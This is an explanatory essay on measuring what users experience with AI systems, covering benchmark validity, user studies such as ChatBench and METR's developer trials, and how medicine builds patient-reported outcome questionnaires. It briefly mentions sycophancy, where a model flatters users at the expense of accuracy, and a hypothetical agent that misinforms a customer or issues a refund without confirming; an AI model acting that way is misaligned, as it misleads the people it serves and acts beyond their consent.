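# Learning What Users Experience and Want When Evaluating AI Systems

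## What a benchmark score leaves out of a user's experience

Evaluating an AI system means finding out what it can do, how reliably it does it, and how that affects people. Developers and researchers evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems by their scores on the same tasks.

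In a smaller body of work, researchers study the people who use AI systems or are affected by them. They interview users, send out questionnaires, ask people which of two answers they prefer, read usage records and run experiments. They borrow from usability research, survey methods and medicine, where patients have reported on their own health by questionnaire for decades. Some of the people they study never use the system themselves, such as a loan applicant whose file a bank runs through a model.

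### How a benchmark produces a score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon, which the benchmark's makers then make a claim about. Their example is GSM8K, a widely used set of mathematics problems meant to represent multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, so a system's score is the percentage of its answers that match the reference answers.

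That 90% shows only that the system gave the expected answer to nine in ten of these problems under this marking rule. "The system reasons well about mathematics" is a larger claim, because nobody can observe reasoning ability directly. Social scientists call an unobservable quality that a measure is meant to capture a construct. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, to show how that reading can fail. AIME questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a system handles problems with large, awkward numbers.

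In one review, 29 experts read 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks, drawn from major conferences up to 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. Human ratings were used in 13.0%, and only 1.8% relied on them alone. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds the term ecological validity, the extent to which a test setting reflects the complexity of actual use. It cites work on audio models in which none of 20 datasets correlated strongly with performance in live interaction.

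Some benchmarks do include a conversation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, which are AI systems that can act on a company's records as well as talk. A language model plays the customer from a written brief. The agent talks to this customer, consults the company's policy and uses software tools to change the database. A program then gives the agent a score of 1 if the database is identical to the one correct end state and the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much two different choices would save. The agent passes if the return is the only change to the database and the figures 54.04 and 41.64 both appear in its messages.

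Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Six successes in eight attempts give 0.75 for a single attempt and 15/28, or about 0.54, for two attempts both succeeding. This adds information about reliability, but each attempt is still marked only on the database and the required figures. Yao and colleagues concede that an attempt marked 1 may not be a success, since an agent could issue the return without asking the customer to confirm it.

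### Four questions about one refund

Such a check leaves out parts of the user's experience. Suppose a woman orders a $60 kettle and it arrives cracked. On Thursday she opens the shop's chat window during her lunch break, hoping to get her money back in time to buy another before her parents visit on Saturday. The agent asks for her order number three times. It offers her a voucher, and offers it again after she declines. After forty minutes it refunds $60 to the right card, as the shop's policy requires.

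*Was the output correct?* Yes. A program that compared the database with the correct end state would award a 1.

She achieved less than the score of 1 suggests. The bank takes five days to process the refund, so she won't have a kettle on Saturday, and she has lost her lunch break. Usability researchers have had terms for this since the 1990s, and *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the current definitions. Efficiency compares the results with the time, effort and money used, and effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Effectiveness therefore depends on who specifies the goal. An evaluator who writes down "refund" will count a full success, even though the woman would have written "a working kettle by Saturday".

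A benchmark score doesn't record whether a system was maddening to use. ISO defines user experience as the perceptions and responses that result from using a system or expecting to use it, including emotions, comfort and beliefs.

*Was she better off later?* She is $60 better off than if she had given up. But suppose a toaster arrives broken in the autumn and she doesn't bother to claim because she remembers the kettle. The nearest ISO term, harm from use, covers bad consequences for health, safety, finances or the environment. It doesn't cover later gains, so an evaluator has to ask about those separately.

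A user can also be satisfied when the agent has failed. A courteous agent might wrongly tell her that the refund period has expired. She thanks it, gives it five stars and never learns that she has lost $60.

Experiments that put scores, results and users' beliefs side by side find such gaps outside invented cases too. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play τ-bench's customers, the participants judged 33% of the passed conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of the failed ones successful. (They were acting from a brief, with nobody's own money at stake.)

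### From a concept to a measurement

Suppose the shop now wants to measure how frustrating its agent is. Frustration can't be measured directly, and political scientists have long had the same difficulty with democracy. Robert Adcock and David Collier set out a four-level scheme for such cases in 2001, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted it to generative AI.

The background concept is the full range of meanings that people attach to a word. For frustration, these include irritation, helplessness, the sense of wasted time, and the suspicion that the company is stalling on purpose. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that selects from these meanings and ties the selection to observable signs. The shop might define frustration as "the feeling of being held back from a goal by needless obstacles" and list its signs: customers repeat information, ask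 for a human, or report the feeling when asked. A measurement instrument is a tool for recording those signs, such as a question with a five-point scale or instructions for people who read transcripts. Measurements are the results the shop gets when it applies the instrument to actual conversations.

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, whose creators gave only a high-level definition of a stereotype and left crowdworkers to fill in the rest from their own, possibly contradictory, understanding. A thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer has much the same problem, since people may press it because the answer was right or because it was kind.

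Users can take part at every level, but their influence differs a great deal. Usually they come in at the end, when their answers make up the measurements and somebody else has already decided what the question means. Wallach and colleagues see the best opportunities for users to take part at systematization, when the definition is still under discussion, and at what they call interrogation, when people check instruments and results before anyone relies on them. In their running example, a measure of text that demeans social groups, people with disabilities might object that the list of linguistic patterns omits a familiar one, calling them "inspirational". Members of a group can also serve as annotators, though outsiders often find the instruments hard to engage with. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, likewise want a wide range of users to help create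 test scenarios. They lead organisations that run such evaluations, so they have a stake in what they recommend.

Interrogation means collecting several kinds of evidence about validity. The easiest check on the shop's frustration score is whether the definition and the questions look reasonable to customers (face validity). A more demanding check is whether they cover what customers mean by frustration and nothing else (content validity). The score should agree with an established measure of frustration (convergent validity) and differ from measures of other things, such as anger about the cracked kettle (discriminant validity). It should match what the shop already knows, for instance that long waits frustrate people (hypothesis validity), and help predict outside events such as closed accounts (predictive validity). The shop should also ask what will happen once managers act on the score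 (consequential validity). For example, if they reward the agent for asking fewer questions, it may stop checking who the customer is.

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, stresses that the scheme also suits qualitative work. An interviewer who sorts customers' stories under "frustration" should also define that term for the reader.

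### Users, affected parties and lived experience

The kettle buyer is a user because she operated the agent herself. An affected party is anyone a system has consequences for, whether or not they use it. In the bank example, the loan officer is the user and the applicant is an affected party. A pop-up survey in the bank's software would reach the officer but not the applicant.

Official texts make a similar distinction. *Appendix A* of the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, lists end users separately from affected individuals and communities. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives the "affected person" the right to demand an explanation of certain decisions from the organisation that used the system. Some definitions of "user" are broader, however. ISO's includes people who only use a system's output, and some researchers count a patient as a user of the chatbot that a doctor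 consults.

Evidence about either group comes as self-report or as behaviour. Self-report is what people say about their own experience, results or wishes, as when the kettle buyer gives the chat two stars and writes "never again". Behaviour is what they do, such as retyping a request or closing the window. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of 7,400 test cases sampled from more than 70,000 logs of real conversations, treats the feedback signals in those logs as the true record of user experience. Such signals can be collected at scale without asking anyone to fill in a form, but they are ambiguous. A customer who leaves without a word may be content or may have given up, and one who returns every week may have no other way to reach the shop.

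Lived experience is broader than either kind of evidence. It is what using a system, or being subject to one, is like for a person given the circumstances of their life. Forty minutes in a chat window is a different experience for someone with a free afternoon than for someone who needs the $60 for food. *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, by Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, traces the term to the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey and to phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience from the first-person point of view. The paper quotes the *Oxford English Dictionary* on "personal knowledge about the world gained through direct, first-hand involvement in everyday events". Its own definition describes lived experience as retrospective, emotional and contextual.

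"Retrospective" matters for measurement because people can remember an experience differently from how they felt at the time. Critics object that the whole notion lacks scientific rigour. Gautam and colleagues answer that first-hand accounts complement data-driven methods and can expose harms that developers overlook. They also warn against treating these accounts as direct truth, because culture and circumstance shape how people interpret what happened to them.

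### Is experience a construct of its own?

Researchers disagree about what people's reports are evidence of. Some consider them a noisy proxy for results and think that anyone who can measure the results directly should do so. Yao and colleagues take this view when judging whether an agent has resolved a task, and use a database check to replace "subjective and noisy human judgments". The argument has merit because people misremember, and they may reward a system for sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. The customer who gave five stars to the agent that cost her $60, for example, provided poor evidence of whether it had handled her refund correctly.

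Others hold that experience is a separate construct that only the person who had it can report. No database records whether someone felt patronised. Medicine treats pain this way, and its patient-reported outcome measures are tested questionnaires that take the patient's answer without a clinician's interpretation. *UXBench* falls somewhere between the two views, since it aims to measure experience but infers it from signals in the logs.

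*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 162 participants each worked with one of six models after reading a page that described it accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, and the description made no detectable difference to it. On two rating scales, the change in participants' opinion of the model was almost unrelated to the quality of their work (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11, where 0 means no linear relation). It was more strongly related to whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and to their gain in confidence (0.47 and 0.36).

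Because those ratings depend partly on users' expectations, they are a questionable measure of capability. They seem better suited to measuring satisfaction, which should reflect expectations because ISO defines it as the extent to which a person's responses to using a system meet that person's needs and expectations.

The near-zero coefficients are weaker evidence than they look, though. An AI judge, a model that scores outputs in place of a person, scored the work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only about 0.30, roughly as well as the raters agreed with one another. Noise of that size can hide a real link between quality and opinion. "It met my expectations" and "I think better of it now" are also similar in meaning. Morabito and colleagues reply that participants gave the two answers at different times and on different scales, which helps, but both still come from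 the same person about the same session.

The two camps are easier to reconcile once each says which question it is asking. The bank's records show whether the refund reached the right card, and the customer's opinion on that can only add error. But the transcript gives only hints about whether the forty minutes were maddening, so an evaluator has to ask her. The hard cases concern what happens later, such as which customers stop claiming refunds they are owed. If customers' reports help predict this after an evaluator has accounted for correctness and cost, they contain information that the results lack. If they don't, the case for collecting them rests on the view that a maddening exchange is bad in itself.

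## Experiments that compare scores, results and users' beliefs

Benchmark scores and users' opinions are both easy ways to estimate how well people do with an AI system. Researchers check these estimates by measuring what people actually achieve. Exam questions and programming tasks suit such experiments because it is fairly clear when an answer is right or a task is finished.

### From a model's accuracy to a person's

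In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and had people answer them with a chatbot's help. The questions covered physics, moral judgement and three levels of mathematics. The main study had 650 participants from Prolific, a website for paid research studies, who earned $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer.

Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, which ran on either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants were randomly assigned a model, and also randomly assigned either to go straight to the chatbot or to try each question alone first. They had to send at least one message and couldn't paste in the question, but could otherwise use the chatbot as they liked.

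Chang and colleagues also put every question to each model 50 times with no person involved. In the letter-only version, the model had to reply with just A, B, C or D, as several public leaderboards require. In the free-text version, the model could answer without restrictions on its response, and GPT-4o then picked out the answer.

Letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 percentage points, and free-text scores differed by 10. On high-school mathematics, people got 41% right alone and 70% when they used GPT-4o from the start. On the same questions, GPT-4o alone scored 49% in the letter-only version and 85% in free text, so the letter-only score understated the joint result and the free-text score overstated it.

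Correct answers by subject, with free-text scores for the models and results for people who went straight to the chatbot:

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | Person with GPT-4o | Llama alone | Person with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High-school mathematics | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
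| Moral scenarios | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone. People using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 9 points, or by 5 if they had tried each question themselves first. A firm that compared the two models by benchmark would greatly overestimate how much worse its users would do with Llama, the smaller model.

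The scores also poorly predicted which questions people would get right. Across questions, the correlation between the model's free-text accuracy and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. If people had been as accurate as the model, apart from sampling noise, the correlation would have been at least 0.88. Chang and colleagues then added people's unaided accuracy to the prediction, which raised the correlation to 0.55 for participants who tried the questions first and 0.63 for the others. Knowing how well people and the model each do alone is therefore not enough to predict with much confidence how well they will do together.

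The transcripts suggest why. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify them, and only 34% of the conversations resembled the benchmark, with the participant typing a near-exact version of the question and submitting the model's answer. They also examined more than 300 conversations in which the participant answered wrongly although GPT-4o, on its own, had got the question right all 50 times. The model had given the participant the right answer in only 36% of these, and a wrong answer or no clear one in the rest. So participants more often went wrong by asking a different question, for instance by leaving out information that a mathematics problem needed, than by failing to use a correct answer.

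Conversation could also help. Some participants ended up with the correct answer to questions that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had supplied the correct answer.

Chang and colleagues banned pasting to imitate a person who has a question in mind and no text to copy, and they treat the free-text score as an estimate of what pasting would achieve. The ban may exaggerate the gap for someone who has the question on a worksheet. Both models also date from 2024, and a newer one might ask for missing information. The exact figures are therefore less likely to hold up than the explanation, which is that people often leave out information that a benchmark question includes.

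Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had found a similar pattern among programmers a year earlier. In *The RealHumanEval*, they gave 243 people, most of them students, 35 minutes of coding tasks with one of seven models or with none. People worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, but not in proportion to the scores. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than that of the smaller CodeLlama-7b on the coding benchmark HumanEval, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

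Users' opinions were no better a guide. Participants rated the larger CodeLlama 3.3 out of 10 for helpfulness and the smaller one 4.2, even though they worked faster with the larger one. The larger model's chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others, and several people complained about the wait. These comparisons are rough because each group had only about 30 people, but they raised the question that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, took up the following year.

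### What developers believed about their speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, from projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

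Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as the change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative value means that AI saved time. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' forecasts implied 76 minutes with AI, and their estimates after the study implied about 80. The measured effect was +19%, or 119 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from +2% to +39%. Forecasts by outside experts, who were given a description of the trial, were further off than the developers'. Economists predicted a time saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

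The developers also reported how long they had spent on each task, so the completion times were self-reports too. Their forecasts for single tasks were fairly good, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual time. But they misjudged how the time a task took compared with the time it would have taken otherwise. Nobody did the same task both ways, so they had to imagine one side of that comparison. Self-reports about the same work can thus be good enough for one question and badly wrong for another.

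Screen recordings show that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. The share with no visible activity also rose somewhat. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. Some said AI made the work take less effort, which may have made it feel quicker, though the trial didn't test this.

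The programmer Simon Willison suspected that a learning curve caused the slowdown. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor, and the one person with over 50 hours of practice did get faster. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied that earlier studies had found speed-ups among people with no more experience. He added that long practice with AI might make developers slower without it, which would inflate the measured benefit. This dispute over the cause does not remove the gap between the developers' beliefs and their results, because inexperienced users who are losing time could in principle notice it.

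Becker and colleagues warn against applying the 19% slowdown to other settings. The developers they studied worked to high standards on large, mature projects they knew well, so an AI assistant had less to contribute. The same tools might have saved a lot of time on a small new project or in unfamiliar code.

Opinions and measurements also differ across the wider literature. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and classified 167 reported effects on productivity. Of the effects based on developers' perceptions, 71.1% were positive, compared with 54.5% of those based on objective measures. They call this comparison exploratory because several effects often came from the same paper and the studies differed in many other ways. They also noticed that some questionnaires can't distinguish harm from no effect. A developer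 who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that the tool made no difference or made things worse.

### When developers refused to work without AI

AI tools improved quickly after the first trial, so METR began another in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in a February update that the new data did not reliably measure the effect of AI.

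The estimated change in time taken was −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new recruits (−15% to +9%). Both estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero, so the data can't rule out that AI made no difference.

The larger problem was that a growing share of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join told METR that they were holding some tasks back for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI saves the most time, the average saving on the remaining tasks understates the average across all their tasks.

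Some developers who submitted such tasks did not finish them when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Time records were also less accurate because people worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more developers from taking part.

METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The argument for a lower bound is reasonable, but it assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up most. They may well be right when a job takes two hours with AI and twenty without. Still, developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI saved them time at all,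 which is a reason for caution.

The refusals show that some people want the tool enough to turn down $50 an hour rather than work without it, whether or not it makes them faster. They may value the lower effort, or they may have lost the habit of working without it.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and a return to tasks that the researchers choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but even more people might refuse to join.

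### Faster work and more valuable work

Measured time savings can also overstate how much AI helps. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. Without AI, the researcher might not have built it at all, because it matters little to the project.

METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of 349 technical workers, carried out between February and April 2026. The median answer on speed was that AI made people three times as fast. Three other questions were about the value of the work. One asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would have to hire as a replacement. The median answers to these three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

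METR gives an example of how output measured in time can rise much more than its value. An academic spends 10% of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works as before for the rest of the week. Measured by how long the work would have taken without AI, the week's output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times what it was. But if the website adds little to the academic's research, the value of the week's work has barely changed.

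Questions about value are better, but the answers are still beliefs. METR worded two of the value questions so that their answers should roughly agree, but they didn't. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial, though they may also do different work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI.

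The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, estimated the current gain at 2 times and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The estimate for March 2025 is close to what developers in the trial believed at about that time. They thought they were saving 20% of their time, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but the trial measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people doing different work, so the trial doesn't prove the survey's respondents wrong, but it is a reason not to treat their current estimate as a measurement.

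### Right once and right every time

Some of what frustrates users shows up in a benchmark if its makers count results differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models six times on each of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The four questions in each of the 136 families share the same logic but differ in names, layout or other details.

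The usual score is the share of single attempts that succeed. Kelly and colleagues added a stricter one, which extends the pass^k measure that Yao and colleagues used for customer-service agents. It estimates the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, sixteen in total:

family score = product over the four questions of C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here c is the number of correct answers in six attempts. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. It gets 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%. But C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) is 5/15, so its family score is only 33%.

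The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. On the stricter score they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. If a model that is right 97% of the time failed at random, it would get all sixteen attempts at a question right only 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The models did better because many of their errors were on the same few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on every attempt, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

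That division matters to users. Someone can learn that an assistant always miscounts objects in photographs and stop asking it to count them. An assistant that counts correctly one day and incorrectly the next is harder to work with, because one success doesn't show that it can be trusted with the task.

Users notice unreliability because they use a system repeatedly. If it answers 97% of requests correctly and its errors are independent, a person who makes 30 requests in a week has a 60% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. They don't know which answers will be wrong, so they must check every answer or accept the risk. Checking is hard when an answer is nearly right, and in 40% of the failed cases the models were off by one or had a single element wrong. People also can't judge the risk by how easy a question seems to them. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among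 the tasks that people found easiest and the models got wrong most often.

These error rates don't carry over to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Human volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, but each answered a question only once, so we don't know how people would score over sixteen attempts. Kelly and colleagues expect inconsistency to confuse and frustrate users, but they didn't measure users' frustration.

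Stricter scoring therefore brings a benchmark closer to daily use, but it doesn't replace a test with users. Each model still received a complete question, while ChatBench's participants often left something out. Asking users afterwards can't replace measuring what they achieve with the system either, since METR's developers misjudged the effect of AI by 39 percentage points.

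## How medicine measures what patients experience

The developers in METR's study misjudged something a clock could check, but no device can check how much pain a person is in. Medical researchers have therefore had to work out how to get trustworthy answers from patients. Their main tool is the patient-reported outcome measure (PROM), a tested questionnaire on which patients report their own health.

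### Why clinicians began to ask

A patient may still be unable to climb the stairs after a blood test shows that their inflammation has fallen. For pain, symptoms and physical functioning, NIH Collaboratory's *Outcomes Measured via Direct Patient Report* calls the patient "the unique and privileged source of information". For hospital stays, by contrast, records can confirm or correct what the patient remembers.

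Clinicians also miss symptoms that patients would mention if asked. Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017) write in *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring* that clinicians fail to detect the symptoms of people with advanced cancer up to half the time. According to research summarised in *Feasibility of implementing a text-based symptom-monitoring program*, clinicians underestimate moderate and severe symptoms more often than they overestimate them, and patients go undertreated as a result.

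The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) became interested in patient questionnaires because companies wanted to make claims on product labels about how patients feel. FDA's *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009) explains how the agency evaluates questionnaires used to support such claims.

The FDA wants patients to answer for themselves and discourages proxy reports, in which someone else answers as if they were the patient. A parent can't validly report how intense a baby's pain is, but can report that the baby cried and drew up its legs.

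PROMs also differ from patient-reported experience measures (PREMs), which cover the care itself, such as how long patients waited, whether anyone explained the side effects, and whether staff listened. A patient can receive attentive care and still be in pain, or recover well after a miserable week on the ward. In the kettle buyer's case, whether she had a working kettle by Saturday is an outcome, and being asked for her order number three times is part of her experience of the service.

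### From interviews to a questionnaire

Suppose a company wants to state on a new arthritis drug's label that the drug reduces fatigue. FDA's later guidance, *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), advises companies to begin by writing down three things. The meaningful aspect of health is the part of life patients care about, such as having the energy to get through a day. The concept of interest is what the questionnaire will measure, perhaps the severity of fatigue over the past week. The context of use covers who will answer, when, and in what kind of trial.

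The concept of interest may cover only part of what patients care about. FDA's example is a test of how far someone can walk in six minutes, which measures just one aspect of how well their legs work.

In concept interviews, researchers ask people with arthritis open questions, such as what a bad day is like. One person may describe having to lie down after a shower, and another losing track of conversations. The interviews continue until saturation, the point at which further interviews add nothing new that matters. FDA sets no minimum number of interviews and puts more weight on their quality and the variety of patients. This makes sense because interviews with twenty similar people could stop turning up anything new before researchers had heard what other patients experience.

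*Item writing.* The researchers turn what patients told them into questions, or items, and keep the patients' own words where they can. FDA prefers items about what patients did over items about what they could do, because people may say they can do a task that they never attempt. It also prefers short recall periods, because when patients have to average their symptoms over a long time, how they feel while answering influences the answer. Each item should cover one thing, so "I felt tired and sad" should be split into two items.

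In 2009 the FDA listed the visual analogue scale, a line of fixed length on which patients mark their state, among the usual formats. But by 2025 it generally recommended against the scale, partly because patients can't complete it over the phone and the line's length can vary between screens.

In cognitive interviews, patients then go through the draft and explain how they understood each item and chose their answer. If several take "tired" to mean sleepy when the researchers meant exhausted, the item needs new wording. Researchers also drop items that nearly everyone answers the same way, that duplicate others, or that patients consider irrelevant. The FDA asks researchers to record each change and the reason for it.

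This work comes before most of the statistics because a questionnaire can produce consistent scores and still omit the symptom that bothers patients most, and no later test can fix that omission. Even careful wording leaves some ambiguity. *Artificial intelligence and the future of patient-centered outcomes* (2025) points out that a trained interviewer can clear up a misunderstanding on the spot, which a fixed question can't, and proposes using AI interviewers to do this for large samples.

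### Checking whether the scores are consistent

A reliable questionnaire gives similar scores when a patient's health has not changed. To test this, researchers give it to stable patients twice. The gap must be long enough for patients to forget their answers but short enough for their health to stay the same.

Researchers also check internal consistency, which is whether answers to different items rise and fall together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

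α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)

Here k is the number of items, and variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose four patients rate how often three statements applied to them in the past week, from 0 (never) to 4 (always):

| Patient | I felt exhausted | I had to lie down | I gave up on a task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
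| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Each item has a variance of 1.25, so the three variances add up to 3.75. The totals have a variance of 8.75. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 3.75/8.75), or 0.86. The totals vary this much because patients who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. If the items were uncorrelated, the totals would have a variance of 3.75 and alpha would be 0. Researchers often look for a value of at least 0.7, and they use far more than four patients.

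It is easy to read too much into a high alpha. Printing the same question three times would produce an alpha of 1 if people answered consistently. An alpha of 0.86 also doesn't show that the items measure fatigue, since low mood could make people lie down and give up on tasks too. The FDA warns that alpha may not be sufficient evidence of reliability without a test on two occasions.

A low alpha is not a flaw in some questionnaires. The FDA distinguishes items that reflect a single underlying condition from items that together make up what is being measured. Washing, dressing, eating and walking are all parts of independent living, for example, but a patient may struggle with one and manage the rest. Developers of such a scale have to justify the items they chose and how they weighted them.

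Most symptoms have no gold standard to compare scores with, because only the patient knows the true answer. So researchers test validity by predicting how the scores should behave and then checking. For example, people with severe arthritis should report more fatigue than people with a mild form. Researchers also check responsiveness, which is the ability to detect change. When other evidence shows that patients have got better or worse, their scores should change too.

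### The smallest change that matters

In a large trial, even a trivial difference in scores can be statistically significant. Researchers therefore try to find the smallest change that patients consider important. They mostly use an anchor, a measure that is easier to interpret than the score itself. The FDA gives the example of a questionnaire on how annoying patients find incontinence, for which the anchor could be a 50% fall in the number of episodes.

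Another anchor is the patient's own judgment of whether they have improved. Suppose that after three months, the scores of arthritis patients who say they feel a little better have dropped by 2.5 points on the 12-point fatigue total, and the scores of those who feel the same have dropped by 0.5. The 2-point difference is a candidate for the threshold. Researchers can also derive a threshold from the spread of the scores, but FDA accepts that only as supporting evidence, because the spread doesn't measure what patients value.

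*Identification of meaningful individual-level change thresholds for worsening* examined how much common symptoms of cancer treatment, such as pain, nausea and insomnia, must worsen for the change to be meaningful for an individual patient. Patients at 26 cancer practices reported these symptoms weekly and filled in a broader quality-of-life questionnaire every few months. The analysis used their answers at the start and after three months.

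A patient who says "I'm a little better" is comparing today with a remembered state, and that comparison can be wrong. The developers in METR's trial misjudged a similar comparison, with a state they had to imagine. Patients who know they are taking the new drug may also expect to feel better, so FDA considers these judgments less useful when patients know which treatment they are getting.

Thresholds can mislead when researchers apply them to averages. Suppose the drug lowers average fatigue by 0.4 points, well short of the threshold of 2. Every patient may have improved by an amount too small to notice, or one in five may have improved by 2 points and the others not at all. The FDA therefore likes to see a plot of how many patients reached each level of change.

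In a 2023 draft guidance on trial endpoints, the FDA says it usually prefers comparing full scores to sorting patients into "improved" and "not improved". A company that uses a cut-off should set it in advance and show that patients see a meaningful difference between the states on either side. The FDA also warns about using percentage changes. If one patient's score rises from 5 to 10 and another's falls from 10 to 5, the average score stays the same, but the average percentage change is +25%.

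### Two trials of symptom reporting in cancer care

Hospitals can also use patients' reports to guide ongoing treatment. Between 2007 and 2011, Basch and colleagues enrolled 766 people who were starting chemotherapy for metastatic cancer at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Patients in the usual-care group discussed symptoms at appointments and could phone between visits. The others reported on 12 common symptoms through a website. The oncologist saw a summary of these reports at each visit, and a nurse received an email if a symptom was severe or getting worse.

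Median survival was 31.2 months with symptom reporting and 26.0 months with usual care. After adjustment for age, cancer type and other factors, the hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the death rate was about 17% lower in the reporting group. Nurses responded to 77% of the alerts with a specific step, such as phone advice, medication or a change of dose. Patients in the reporting group also stayed on chemotherapy longer, an average of 8.2 months compared with 6.3. The nurses' responses or the longer chemotherapy could explain the longer survival, but the trial couldn't separate their effects.

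The result came from one hospital, and the interval almost reaches 1, the value for no effect. Basch and colleagues had designed the trial to measure quality of life, which improved. They later decided to analyse survival as well, but made that decision before they looked at the data.

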